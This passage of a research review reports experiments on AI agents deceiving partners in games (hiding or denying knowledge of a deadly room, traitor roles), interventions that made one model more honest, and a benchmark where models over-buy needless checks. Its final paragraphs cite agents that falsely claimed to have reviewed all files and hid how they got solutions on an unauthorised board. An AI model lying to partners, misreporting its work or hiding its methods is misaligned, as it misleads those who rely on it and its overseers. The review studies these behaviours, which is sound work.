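In 94% of runs, at least one uninformed agent entered the death room. If the three uninformed agents had chosen rooms at random, this would have happened in 58% of runs. They probably did worse than chance because the agents tried to take one room each, which sends someone to the death room whenever the informed agent takes a food room. Even when the informed agent openly identified the death room, at least one uninformed agent entered it in 81% of runs, compared with 95% of all other runs.

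To see why warnings did so little, Casey and colleagues looked at 237 uninformed agents that had received a warning in a run with an honest informed agent. About half expressed doubt, for example by challenging the warning or asking for a justification. Of these, 44% entered the death room, compared with 21% of those that did not express doubt. Among Claude Sonnet 5 agents, the figures were 75% and 10%.

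This is a correlation, so doubt may not have caused all of the difference. Overall, about a third of the warned agents entered the death room, or roughly one per run. If agents that believed the warning quickly claimed the food rooms, an agent that was still asking questions might have entered the death room because it was the only one left. Casey and colleagues ruled out the explanation that agents expressed doubt because someone had already assigned them to the death room. Only 15 agents had been assigned to it, and they were less likely than the others to express doubt.

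The break-even rule suggests that the agents should have listened. Suppose an agent hears a warning about the room it is about to enter, and it can share a food room with one other agent instead. If the warning is true, moving raises its score by 2, from −1 to 1. If the warning is false, moving lowers its score by 1, from 2 to 1. Heeding warnings therefore raises the agent's score on average as long as fewer than two-thirds of warnings are false. In this game, only about 6% of the agents that received a warning were warned about a harmless room by an uninformed agent.

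The agents had no reason to think that anyone was informed, and a rival that wanted a food room to itself could have invented a warning. In a second version of the game, Casey and colleagues told all four agents that one of them knew where the death room was, without saying which one. This true statement made the warnings believable. Among runs with an honest informed agent, the share in which at least one agent entered the death room fell from 88% to 0.4%, or one run in 229.

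The same sentence sharply reduced deception by the informed agent in six of the eight models, for example from 90% to 0% in GPT-5.6 Sol and from 100% to 18% in Claude Opus 5. The transcripts suggest that the other agents now pressed the informed agent to identify itself, so it could no longer mislead them by staying silent and had to confess or lie. Most models confessed, but runs in which the informed agent relied mainly on a false statement rose from 1 to 42. In 39 of these, it denied having the information, and Grok accounted for 28 of the 42.

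Casey and colleagues also tried to make one model, Qwen3.6-27B, more honest. It was the informed agent, and its three partners were copies of Google's Gemma 4 31B. Without intervention, Qwen deceived its partners in 86% of 49 runs. Steering, which shifts the model's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty while it runs, reduced deception to 0% at its strongest setting. Training the model to prefer honest answers reduced it to 6%.

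Two senders were almost equally honest, but receivers responded to them differently. The steered model wrote longer warnings, and 4% of its partners expressed doubt and none entered the death room. The trained model wrote short warnings, and 37% of its partners expressed doubt and at least one entered the death room in 22% of runs. The length of the warnings may not have caused the difference, but the comparison shows that an honest sender can still fail if receivers do not believe it.

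The strongest steering also reduced how often Qwen had a food room to itself, from 80% of runs to 27%. Honesty was therefore much less beneficial here than among the larger models, perhaps because Gemma believed the warnings and claimed the safe rooms faster than Qwen.

### Traitors in a group

*The Traitors* (Curvo, 2025) tests receivers that know how many liars there are but not who they are. Three of the ten agents are traitors, and the rest are faithful. Each night, the traitors remove one faithful agent. Each day, the survivors talk and then vote to remove someone. The faithful agents win if they remove all the traitors, and the traitors win once they make up at least half of the survivors. Curvo ran ten games with each of three older models, using the same model in every role.

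| Model | Faithful agents' votes that named a traitor | Traitors that survived |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 55% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 93% |

On the first day, three of the eight other survivors are traitors, so a faithful agent that voted at random would name a traitor 37.5% of the time. On later days, the chance is between 25% and 50%. GPT-4o agents did far worse than this, so the discussion misled them, and they would have identified traitors more often by ignoring everything they heard and voting at random.

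Curvo suggests that models may be getting better at deception faster than at detecting it. But each model's faithful agents faced traitors running the same model, so the results can't separate skill at deceiving from skill at detecting deception. Putting GPT-4o traitors among faithful DeepSeek agents, and the reverse, could distinguish the two. The averages for the two models other than GPT-4o are also uncertain, with standard deviations of around 30 percentage points across ten games.

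### Relying on imperfect partners

A low score in these games can mean that a model misjudged its partner's reliability or that it chose badly given what it believed. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) removes much of this ambiguity by stating the probabilities and costs in the prompt. Its test contains 324 scenarios, each with three decisions about whether to rely on a partner, check its work, help it or use a costly alternative. The partners mostly make mistakes rather than lie, so the test measures how models use evidence about reliability more than how they handle deception.

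For each choice a after a history of events h, Chu and Huang calculated the expected total cost

Q(h, a) = expected cost now + Σ P(o | h, a) × V(h, a, o),

where o is what the agent might observe next and V is the lowest expected cost from then on. The best choice is the one with the smallest Q. This includes the value of what the agent learns.

In one scenario, an agent must complete a job of type X, then one of type Y, then another of type X. For each type, its partner is skilled with probability 0.7. A skilled partner succeeds 90% of the time and an unskilled one 30% of the time. After the first job, a software change may alter the partner's skill at X. For the last job, a guaranteed backup costs 3.50, while delegating has an expected cost of 3.18 if the first job succeeded and 5.88 if it failed, so the agent should delegate only if the first job succeeded. The result of the Y job should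 not affect this choice.

Seven models each went through every scenario once. The next table shows how often all three decisions were optimal, and how often the models made three particular kinds of choice.

| Model | All three decisions optimal | Bought a check that wasn't worth its cost (of 32) | Skipped a worthwhile check (of 42) | Chose to learn when it paid to (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
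| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81% | 26 | 0 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 78% | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 75% | 13 | 4 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62% | 29 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58% | 21 | 8 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 57% | 14 | 5 | 3 |

The models checked too much far more often than too little. Overall, they bought a check in 48% of the cases where it wasn't worth the cost and skipped it in 7% of the cases where it was. More than half of the unnecessary checks had no value because no result could have reduced later costs. In another case, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a check that reduced later costs by only 0.046. People in Ma and colleagues' trust experiment had a similar habit.

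The models were worse at learning from ordinary work. In the 15 scenarios in the last column, the best first choice had a slightly higher immediate cost but showed which partner was reliable. For example, following one adviser's route has an expected immediate cost of 1.860, compared with 1.837 for reserving two advisers' routes. But an agent that reserves both learns only whether at least one of them worked. Over three rounds, the total expected cost is 8.68 for following one adviser and 9.28 for reserving both. Claude Sonnet 5 made the short-sighted choice in 14 of the 15 scenarios. For seven of the scenarios, Chu and Huang also wrote a version that offered similar information as an explicit check, and Sonnet made the best choice in all seven. It seems to recognise the value of information offered at a stated cost, but not of information that comes from trying a partner out.

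Models can also respond to evidence in the right direction and still choose too much protection. In one scenario, the best contract for a partner is the ordinary one after a success and a more expensive, performance-based one after a failure. Gemini and Sonnet chose the performance-based contract after a success and an even more cautious, guaranteed one after a failure.

In 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang gave the models the exact probability of each possible state of the partner, so the models no longer had to apply Bayes' theorem. When earlier events were the same with and without these probabilities, GPT-6 Luna corrected four mistakes and made three new ones, while Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six and made five new ones. Knapp and Stelzeneder's human participants also gained little from knowing the share of liars. Part of the difficulty seems to be turning a probability into a choice.

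Some of the low scores came from answers that the scoring program could not read. Each unreadable answer counted as an error and ended the scenario, so DeepSeek never reached 82 of its 972 decisions and Qwen never reached 98. DeepSeek's readable choices were very good, with the second-lowest excess cost of the seven models. Each model also went through each scenario only once, so the test doesn't show how much a model's answers vary between attempts.

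### How the tests may shape the behaviour

Several of these experiments tell models to deceive or make it an obvious option. Curvo instructs the traitors to deceive. In *When Agents Lie*, the planning prompt asks separately what the agent will do and what it will say in public, which suggests that the two may differ. *Four Bridges* asks agents to maximise their scores and tells the informed agent that its knowledge is secret, though it doesn't instruct agents to deceive. A person given the same instructions might also keep quiet.

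The bidding study allows a partial test of this objection, because Ying and colleagues compared bidders who had permission to deceive with bidders whose instructions did not mention deception. Before any revision, 90–98% of sessions with permission contained a false claim, compared with 84–94% of sessions without it. Explicit permission therefore made little difference there, although both groups had been told to win the contract.

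The stakes in all of these games are imaginary. Casey and colleagues tried raising them by telling the informed agent that the death room was permanently fatal. Only Claude Opus 5 changed its behaviour much, and it still deceived the others in 76% of runs. This might mean that the models give little weight to harm, or that they don't regard a death in a game as harm.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Casey and colleagues argue that this would make models behave better, so the true rates of deception would be higher than the measured ones. But they accept that a model may take deception less seriously when it treats the setting as a game, which would make the true rates lower than the measured ones. It isn't clear which effect is stronger.

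The rates also don't apply to language models in general. In *Four Bridges*, they differed widely even within the GPT-5.6 family, and adding one sentence to the instructions changed most of them. A designer who wants to know how many of an agent's partners will mislead it should test those partners with the instructions they will receive.

Evidence from outside games is more limited, but it suggests that the problem occurs there too. Casey and colleagues cite a study in which agents that had to review a set of files skipped some of them in most runs, and usually hid this or claimed to have read everything. They also cite an investigation in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined about 1,200 agents that coordinated on an unauthorised message board. Some of those agents tested ways to hide how they had obtained their solutions.
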